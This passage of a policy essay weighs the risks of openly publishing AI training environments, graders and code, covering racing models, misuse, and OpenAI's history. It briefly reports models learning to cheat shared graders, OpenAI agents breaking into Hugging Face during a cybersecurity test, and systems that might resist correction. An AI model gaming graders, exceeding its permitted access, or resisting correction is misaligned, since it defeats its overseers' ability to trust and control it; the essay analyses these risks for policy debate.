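Sam Altman, who chaired OpenAI with Musk, gave Levy the fullest version of the insurance argument in an exchange reproduced in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). Levy asked whether a villain could use OpenAI's work too. Altman replied that humanity contains its villains because most people are good, and that he expected many AIs to "work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid that a single AI, vastly more powerful than the rest, would go wrong or fall into a villain's hands with nothing to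 counteract it.

Openness can guard against a dangerous AI system only if other systems are roughly as capable when the trouble starts. Alexander doubted they would be. If AI went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level within a month, the rest of the world would have no time to respond, and even the developer might not be able to control the result. If AI improved slowly, he thought ordinary competition and politics would cope. People once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and governments can break up companies that grow too powerful.

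Altman's insurance is therefore most useful in the cases between these two, where a laboratory can pull ahead faster than regulators can act, but slowly enough for rivals with good tools to stay close. Alexander may also have been too relaxed about slow progress, because he treated government mainly as a check on companies, and a government that can break up a monopoly can also decide who gets to use the best system. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that in 2026 export controls locked foreign nationals out of Anthropic's new Fable model, including Andrej Karpathy, who worked at Anthropic.

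Even systems of equal strength give little protection if they fail together. Bostrom observed that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and that openness could make this more likely because laboratories would reuse each other's code. Suppose ten laboratories train models in the same public coding environment, and its grader accepts copied fixes. All ten models may learn to cheat in the same way, and a model that has learned to do so could be a poor judge of another that does the same. If each laboratory wrote its own grader, the graders would still have flaws, but the flaws would probably differ.

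Having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will be loyal to humans. Bostrom argues by analogy that the existence of many competing *Homo sapiens* did little for the other human species alive at the time. Different AIs could also interact in ways that nobody intended, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. Bostrom describes a favourable case in which developers give their AIs different goals and the AIs compete for human customers much as companies do, but he doubts that the balance would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, he expects something like seventeenth-century Europe, where humans would be like small principalities that attach themselves to a strong power and hope it wins.

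The argument for openness as insurance against concentrated power depends on diversity as well as wide access, and publication promotes only access. A shared interface such as OpenEnv poses little risk to diversity, but shared graders pose more.

### What outsiders can check

Accountability depends less on how quickly AI develops. Bostrom argues for it on the grounds that a developer who overestimates what a system can do will soon find out when it fails at its task, while one who overestimates its safety may not be corrected until something goes badly wrong. That leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. If outsiders are less prone to that bias, their help should improve safety more than it improves performance. Bostrom adds that outsiders may care more about safety because they have less to gain from a successful product. He offers both points as plausible reasoning, without measurements.

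The history of machine learning gives some support to the case for openness. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, uses the statistician David Donoho's phrase "frictionless reproducibility" for a culture in which researchers share tasks, code and benchmarks. Recht credits this culture with faster code and new applications, and with letting people outside a project audit its methods. He traces it to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. The research institute's essay similarly claims that open models allow closer scrutiny of bias and security. These arguments rest on experience with much weaker systems, where a university could usually afford to repeat the work.

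Environments and graders are particularly useful to an auditor because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the training record alone may not expose reward hacking. An auditor who has the grader can feed it wrong answers and see which ones it accepts. An auditor who also has the tasks can check whether the starting state contains a copied solution or a shortcut.

This works only if the auditor has the tools that the laboratory used. A company could publish twenty carefully written environments and train its main product on two thousand others. Open weights do not solve the problem. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the required recipe for the training data. Outsiders can test these models' behaviour in detail but have much less information about how it arose.

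Accountability is also the weakest reason for releasing tools to everyone. A few independent examiners with full access could find most of the faults that the public would, if the laboratory did not choose the examiners and could not stop them from publishing. General release has the advantage that nobody has to select the examiners, and a critic the laboratory dislikes can still examine the tools.

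### Prime Intellect and the market for environments

The monopoly argument now extends to training environments. In August 2025 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, opened a public site where people can share environments and use them for testing or training. More than 30 researchers and companies had contributed during a week of private trials. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) presents the site as a response to a wave of new firms that planned to build environments and sell them exclusively to a handful of large, closed laboratories. The company predicted that open-source models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed, but could lead the field if enough people built and shared them.

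In Bostrom's terms, exclusive sale of training environments lets a large laboratory combine its own work with that of many suppliers while keeping the results from everyone else. Other potential customers then have to build the same environments again, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A public collection removes that duplication. Prime Intellect tried to fill the gaps in its collection by paying bounties for particular environments, and it offered some researchers computing time and a stipend to develop new ones.

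The company had business reasons for wanting this. It offers computing power and training services, which more people will need if they have environments to train in, and it planned to use the contributions for its own next model, INTELLECT-3. According to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, the company had raised $20.5 million from backers including Founders Fund. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the site's future depends partly on a young company's finances. Free environments also don't remove what the launch announcement calls the biggest barrier for new AI companies, which is the infrastructure and cost of training and running large models.

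A year later, the predicted decline had not appeared. Mozilla's September 2026 edition puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task they can handle, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates four months. That task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models were improving faster on this measure. On Epoch's broader index of capabilities, the gap on 1 September was five points, compared with an average of eight.

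These figures suggest that open-weight models can stay close while many of the best environments remain private. They do not settle the matter, because Prime Intellect's prediction was conditional and its own site may have helped. Companies that publish weights can build or buy environments and keep them for themselves, as Reflection did with Beam. The public then gets a strong model, but gets another only if a company decides to publish again. An outside group that wants to train a rival from scratch has no better access to environments than before.

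Closed laboratories can also use public environments. They can add Prime Intellect's collection to their private ones, which is the one-way sharing that left the group in the model with an advantage of 70. Public environments give everyone a better starting point, but they narrow the gap only if outsiders gain more from them than companies that already have many environments.

### Konwinski's research commons

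In mid-2026 Konwinski made a broader case for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". But he objects that, in the name of safety, a few private companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He described the industry's direction to Heath as "feudalism with better branding". Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. According to Heath, he is putting $100 million of his own money into research through the Laude Institute.

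Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy from June 2026 that let the company silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using its model to train competing AI systems. Researchers objected that Anthropic had changed the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and the company reversed the policy. He thinks the deeper problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The episode shows how much discretion hosted access leaves with the owner. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes force a change in a closed product, although here they could object only once they knew about the policy.

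Konwinski wants a research commons, an organisation or network in which scientists from many institutions can do advanced work without joining a private laboratory. It would need large amounts of computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He argues that universities can now hardly reach the systems that grew out of their own research. Heath (2026) reports in *The AI frontier is closing* that the best-paying laboratories pay more than ten times what universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago. The news site Semafor reported in November 2025 that technology companies had also cut back on publishing as competition increased. According to Heath, Konwinski told researchers at a meeting Laude convened in San Francisco that the frontier closes "through a series of decisions", and that they were among the people making those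 decisions.

He supports the plan by arguing that "Safety is error correction". Medicine, aviation and engineering improved, he says, because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so if AI might endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be able to study it. Bostrom makes the same point about outside perspectives, but this plan also includes funding.

Money is also the plan's obvious weakness. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, so his $100 million would pay for a tenth of one at most, and he admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies. He hopes that scarcity will lead to new methods the big laboratories have overlooked. He also told Heath that an open ecosystem could own the benchmarks that determine what models are optimised for. The second hope seems more realistic,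 since a good task and grader cost far less than a frontier training run, and Gym became the standard interface in its field with very little money. A commons of this size could do a lot for accountability, but it would offer little protection against a laboratory whose systems were much stronger than its own.

Konwinski's historical model is the internet. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Telecommunications and computing companies would have preferred closed systems, but new firms could start without their permission. However, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies benefited from those open standards and then built closed systems on top of them. Open protocols prevented a monopoly over the network itself, but a few companies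 still came to dominate search and social media. Free interfaces and environments could similarly become a common base for a handful of closed AI products.

Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, finds another limit in the history of open-source software. The open-source movement set out to give computer users freedom but ended up giving it to developers. The same may well be true of training environments, which are useful only to people who can train or test a model. Someone who uses a chatbot at work benefits indirectly from their publication, if it leads to more competition or better scrutiny.

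A common objection to any sharing is that the United States is in a race with China. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that an authoritarian state is already organised to concentrate power, so a democracy is wrong to compete with it on centralisation. This argument doesn't address how much a given release would help a Chinese laboratory. Some Chinese companies also share their own work. Alibaba, for example, published the weights that the DAPO team started from.

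The same article accepts that some capabilities should stay restricted. If a system could materially help someone make a pathogen, its owner should not hand it to "an unverified stranger". Konwinski's rejection of openness at all costs seems to allow for a similar limit, but he does not specify which tools a commons should hold back or who would decide. Somebody would have to verify users and turn some away, and he objects to Anthropic exercising that power alone. The *Bulletin* article argues that the public should choose such limits openly, but a research commons would find it difficult to set up a body that could do this with more legitimacy than a company has.

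## The case for restriction on safety grounds

Bostrom's main objection to openness applies even to tools that nobody could use as a weapon. The leading developer may at some point need to stop and make its system safe, and it can do this without being overtaken only if its rivals are far enough behind. Anything that helps them catch up, including a good set of training environments, reduces the time available for safety work.

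### How sharing shortens a lead

Bostrom expects open algorithms and code to narrow the gap between developers, and publishing training environments has a similar effect. A laboratory that has spent a year building good coding tasks gives up much of its advantage over laboratories that have not when it releases those tasks.

Bostrom gives the example of a method for controlling an advanced AI that takes six months to design, build and test, and that developers can start on only when the rest of the system works. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or let a rival who may be less careful overtake. The more rivals there are within six months of the leader, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that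 at least one does is 19 per cent with two rivals and 65 per cent with ten. Ten rivals would also find it harder than two to agree to wait.

A close race also discourages developers from adopting safety measures that slow their systems down. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slowdown until somebody found a safety method that reduced speed less, or could use the time to negotiate a worldwide agreement against launching the faster kind. A developer with a rival close behind would probably lose its lead if it accepted the slowdown.

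The argument that secrecy gives the leading developer time for safety work depends on when that work happens and who is ahead. If developers can do most of it while they build the system, the leader doesn't need a long pause at the end. If the safety work takes three years, a nine-month lead is not much better than a two-month one. Secrecy protects whoever is ahead, even a careless company. Such a company may use a one-year lead to get further ahead, and the public might then be safer if a more careful rival caught up.

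The best reply is Bostrom's own suggestion that outsiders may help with safety more than with performance. Suppose a leader is five months ahead but needs six months to finish its control method. Publication cuts the lead to three months, but outside researchers cut the remaining safety work to two, so the leader can now finish in time. Nobody has measured either effect for training environments. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* credits open source with a key part in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but that work depends more on access to weights than to environments.

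Bostrom adds two doubts about the reply. Outsiders may prefer to work on performance, because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. Less conscientious contributors could also dilute the efforts of an unusually careful laboratory. He warns that most laboratories will think they are unusually careful whether or not they are, so they could easily use this second doubt as an excuse for secrecy.

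### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument into a small mathematical model. There are n teams trying to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

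c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is below 1, even the weakest team can beat the most able one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all its precautions.

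Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains seε/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

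s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever se is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent it only by choosing

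s = Δ / e

or full safety if the lead is big enough. This is the model's version of Bostrom's argument, because a leader with half the lead can afford only half the safety. More teams make for smaller leads. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.18 with ten when μ = 2.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

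| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only the weak teams skimp on safety, and if capability matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

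More information about capabilities also raises the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. The information here is how far along each team is, not its code or methods. A public environment can still reveal some of this if laboratories report how well their models do there.

The model has no variable for publication, but a release that gives weak teams the same tools as strong ones would plausibly reduce μ, the range of capability. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. However, Armstrong and his co-authors also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, e. In the two-team case the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so a release that halved both would leave it at 42 per cent. If the release also brought in three new teams,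 the risk would rise to 67 per cent. The effect of a real release would depend on how much goodwill it created and how many competitors it let in, both of which are hard to estimate.

These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first advanced AI is so powerful that only the winner matters, that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, that capabilities stay fixed while the teams choose, and that all teams feel the same enmity towards one another. It leaves out government intervention, customers who avoid unreliable products, and the chance to learn from a small accident before a large one. Changing these assumptions, or adding what the model leaves out, could reduce the danger considerably.

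### Careful and careless builders

Alexander reached a similar conclusion without mathematics. He imagines a far-sighted group in 1920 fearing that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car and post the instructions to every household. However, a small mistake in building the bomb destroys a hemisphere. The plan prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

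Alexander's two AI builders are Dr. Good, who will test a system until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, whose team would then have the advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs while still testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world decides when it starts running. Ilya Sutskever made much the same point in a 2016 email about OpenAI's plans, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

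Alexander also thought that Musk and Altman had worried too much about who would use advanced AI and too little about whether anybody could control it. He observed that Google Maps, despite its fairly simple job and years of testing, still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can correct such errors, but a system more capable than its developers might resist correction, and tests on an earlier, weaker version might not reveal the problem.

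He conceded that openness makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. Slow progress weakens his argument because Dr. Amoral's download would produce only a slightly better system, whose failures would probably be small enough for others to notice and fix. Control would still be a problem, since developers could fail to use the extra time.

Alexander has since withdrawn part of the objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and others had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the leading laboratories. They did not yet know how much computing power and training would matter. He now thinks that people who download a model can use it but not improve on the frontier, and that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are safe,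 that leaves about six months to prepare for dangers from the open ones. He is neutral about open weights but doubts they will last.

This revision is more reassuring about weights than about training tools. Developers use environments, graders and training code to make models better. A Dr. Amoral who downloads them still needs many chips, which excludes most people but not a rich and careless company.

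Progress in 2026 has been faster than in the gradual case that Alexander found reassuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described AI as advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

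This is still much slower than the jump within a month that worried Alexander in 2015. At double speed, a six-month lead puts a company as far ahead in capability as a year's lead once did, but the company still has only six months to test anything. Lifland and his co-authors think the speed will keep rising. They expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

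### Misuse

The argument from misuse applies even if developers are not racing each other. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered people who deliberately use AI to harm others. The report had 26 authors, including Amodei and Jack Clark, and grew out of a workshop at Oxford. It called the threat from competing developers who cut corners on safety "real, important, and urgent" but outside its scope.

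Brundage and his co-authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible, and attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. An attacker without AI has to choose between sending many crude messages and a few careful ones, but AI can write a careful message for every victim.

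They asked AI researchers to reconsider how openly they publish, and proposed three ideas for further study:

- researchers would assess the risks before publishing work in areas of special concern;
- a central provider would license access to a capability;
- groups would share work under arrangements that favour safety and security.

A laboratory could apply the first idea to a training environment by asking what skill a model would learn from it, whether a free environment already teaches that skill, and how much computing power the training would need. The answers could differ widely, even between two environments for computer security. The report recommended exploring these ideas but did not call for a general end to publication.

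Defence also works better against some dangers than others. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts with a strong presumption in favour of openness but raises the concern that attackers will eventually get far ahead of defenders. Programmers can repair software, but human bodies remain about as vulnerable as they are now. A public environment that taught models to find software flaws could therefore help defenders a good deal, while one that taught them to design pathogens might mostly help attackers.

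Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten is less worried about misuse of open weights. He notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI would probably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments would clamp down after the first deaths. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

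Restricting tools to prevent harm requires trusting the laboratories that keep them, and secrecy can hide poor practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many public models and datasets. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and detected this only after the break-in. Because outsiders had never seen the training set-up, they could not have warned the company about it.

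Publication might not have exposed the problem either. It may have come from how OpenAI ran its agents together, in which case a researcher with a copy of one environment might never have reproduced it. Independent examiners inside the company would have had a better chance. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give such examiners roughly the same access as an employee, including to its training processes. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his concession that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

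### Releases that nobody can take back

A laboratory that keeps a tool secret can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote as a possible disadvantage of starting out open. That permanence kept Gym available, but if OpenAI had discovered that an environment taught a dangerous skill, it could only have deleted its own copy and asked others to delete theirs.

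If restrictions come only after a small disaster, a government can ban new releases and punish websites that host old ones, but people who have already downloaded the files will still have them. An old training environment may teach the strongest models little, but it might be well suited to training a malicious group's weaker model.

A tool also becomes public even if only one group publishes it. Suppose twenty groups each have a dangerous environment that they should keep private. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and publishing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The outcome therefore depends on the group that is most optimistic about safety. Bostrom and two co-authors call this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in another paper. The groups could avoid it by agreeing that none of them will publish until several others have also judged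 the release safe.

By the same reasoning, an individual laboratory has less reason to withhold a method, because its rivals may rediscover it anyway. If a researcher needs ten years on average to find an idea, as in the earlier example, the first of ten outsiders searching separately will find it after a year on average. Secrecy then delays the discovery by about a year, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. Environments are often easier to recreate than ideas, since a specialist firm can build another copy of an office program for anyone who pays. But an environment that depends on rare expertise or private data could stay exclusive for much longer.

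Bostrom used a related point to defend early openness. If dangerous AI is many years away, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread by then anyway, so publishing it now does little to make the final race closer. This was a good defence of Gym in 2016, but it is much weaker for a tool released at the end of 2026 if Lifland et al. are even roughly right about 2027.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

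On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around the model's weights, and no incident had forced the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects.

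*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He explained that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. On these figures, an American company that stopped for Bostrom's six months of control work would usually fall behind another American company and might also lose its lead over China.

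Anthropic had postponed a training run without stopping its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gives a median estimate that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The company also adopted a safety measure that resembles a very mild form of Bostrom's slower AI. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of such waits. Gould and Bostock (2026) also did so in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model.

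| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The estimates of the waits' effects assume that developers observe the waits for every new model, so the estimates are larger than the effect of a single pause. They also have wide margins of error. Research can continue during a wait because the developer can still use its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

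Anthropic's delay shows that a company can pause in a close race, at least briefly, so Bostrom's warning that a pause might be impossible may be too strong for short pauses. If the estimate of two to three days is right, Anthropic may also have lost much less than six weeks of its lead. The estimate does not measure what the company gained from better security and from the work of the people it moved. It does suggest that a lead is more useful for finishing a particular piece of safety work than for keeping dangerous AI from arriving.

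Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If a laboratory withholds its environments to protect its lead, and then uses that lead to build stronger models sooner, everyone may have less time for safety work.

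Withholding tools could at best protect a lead of months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow down together. Restricting tools could still matter under such an agreement, because a release might help companies outside the agreement overtake those inside it.

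## The case for releasing some parts and not others

A laboratory can publish its safety methods without its training code, or publish the code without revealing anything about what its best system can do. Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He notes that even the most open laboratories of 2016 held a good deal back. For instance, they could have let outsiders follow research meetings through webcams and microphones in their offices.

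### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

His view on publishing source code and science depends on how close dangerous AI is. Publishing them does little harm while dangerous AI is far off, but when it is near, publishing takes away the leader's chance to pause. He treats data the same way, with two differences. Data may contain private information, and a dataset often serves a single application, so it does less to advance the technology as a whole. Both points apply to training environments. A copy of an email program that contained a real company's messages would expose its staff, and an environment for filling in tax returns would mainly help rivals train models for that task.

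Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds easily meet this condition, because nobody could train a commercial product on a ten-by-ten grid. A method that stops models from cheating a coding grader meets it less clearly. The method makes training safer, but it also makes models better at programming, because they have to learn to fix the code instead of faking a fix. A careless rival would want it for that reason alone. Much safety work on environments and graders probably has both effects, so Bostrom's proviso may apply to a large share of it.

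Bostrom finds that openness about AI capabilities has mixed effects. Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what AI can do and what its developers expect next, but in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams took more risks when they had more information. Openness about capabilities could also make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. Publishing code makes it less likely, because development spreads over more groups and countries and there is less to seize. People also disagree about who should be told what AI can do. Bostrom imagines technocrats who would tell only experts, because they fear another public row like Europe's over genetically modified crops. He also imagines democrats who reply that programmers, chief executives and officials should not settle the matter among themselves.

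Bostrom views openness about goals and governance more favorably. Projects with widely attractive aims gain support by stating them, and rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He suggests ways to strengthen that expectation, such as companies holding shares in one another, joint research ventures, and a neutral third party that monitors everyone's progress.

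The race model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, if a believable promise to share the benefits lowers enmity, e, and publishing code narrows the range of capability, μ. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster works out at

e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

as long as e is no larger than μ. Suppose that a promise halves e from 1 to 0.5 if rivals believe it, and that publication halves μ from 2 to 1.

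| | Rivals do not believe the promise | Rivals believe the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Code stays secret | 42% | 23% |
| Code is public | 67% | 42% |

On these numbers, a laboratory should keep its code secret and persuade its rivals that they will share in the gains. But the halvings are arbitrary, and the two choices may not be independent. Rivals may believe a promise to share only if the laboratory already shares something valuable, such as its code, in which case it cannot achieve the 23 per cent.

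### Open early, closed later

If publishing code does most of its harm in the late stages of AI development, a laboratory could publish freely for years and then stop. It would gain recruits, citations and outside help while publishing did little harm. Bostrom thinks that even people who oppose openness in the late stages may favour it in the early ones for this reason.

Bostrom warned that openness is not a credible promise to share if the laboratory can reverse it. The laboratory could stop sharing just when AI became powerful enough to monopolise, which is the stage that matters most to people who fear a monopoly.

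Early openness might become binding by itself. Bostrom mentions that a norm of publishing might take root among researchers, or that a laboratory might make commitments it can't easily back out of. But the laboratory would then have to go on publishing when the race was close, which is what the policy was meant to avoid. The more credible its promise to stay open, the harder this would be to avoid.

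Someone must also decide when a laboratory should stop publishing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped because its systems have become dangerous or because they have become profitable, and OpenAI had both reasons.

### How OpenAI became less open

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. The court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes another founding commitment, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". Neither commitment required OpenAI to publish everything.

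Within a month the founders were privately discussing an end to openness. In January 2016 Sutskever, who had read Alexander's essay on open AI, wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to "start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He said the company's name meant that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had understood the plan, but its excerpt stops mid-sentence. In the fuller text on Willison's blog, Sutskever adds that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

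The founders had adopted this policy of opening early and closing later, at least informally, in the same year that Bostrom described its flaw. Outsiders who read only the announcement could not have known that the founders had adopted it.

In April 2018, OpenAI issued its Charter, a short statement of principles. The company was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to attach more importance to sharing research on safety, policy and standards. This distinction is close to Bostrom's division between science and safety techniques. The Charter did not specify what would trigger the change, or who outside the company could check that safety was the reason.

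By then OpenAI needed money. It says its leaders had realised in early 2017 that advanced AI would take billions of dollars a year. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

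OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it that July. According to the FindLaw order, one of the terms gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. GPT-3, a much larger language model, followed in 2020. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) notes that people could use it only by paying for access, and that its inner workings stayed secret.

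Sutskever had raised safety concerns three years before Microsoft invested, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so the contract with Microsoft doesn't prove that those concerns were a pretext. But a company that has promised an investor exclusivity would have to stay closed for a while even if its safety staff concluded that publication was harmless.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-seeking business, and he testified that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts came without conditions and that Musk therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", as they put it in their closing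 statement (Michigan Public, 2026).

A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, rather than the charity's general purposes. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts was a disputed question of fact, and sent the case to trial. She also rejected the argument that a donor's condition must add something to what the charity already stands for, so a condition that an open-source organisation stay open source could be enough to create a trust.

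The jury never considered whether Musk had set such a condition. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The charitable-trust claim had a three-year time limit, which put the cut-off at 5 August 2021 (The American Bazaar, 2026). Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI pointed to its 2019 subsidiary, whose draft terms Altman had sent Musk in 2018. Musk had also publicly complained in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open".

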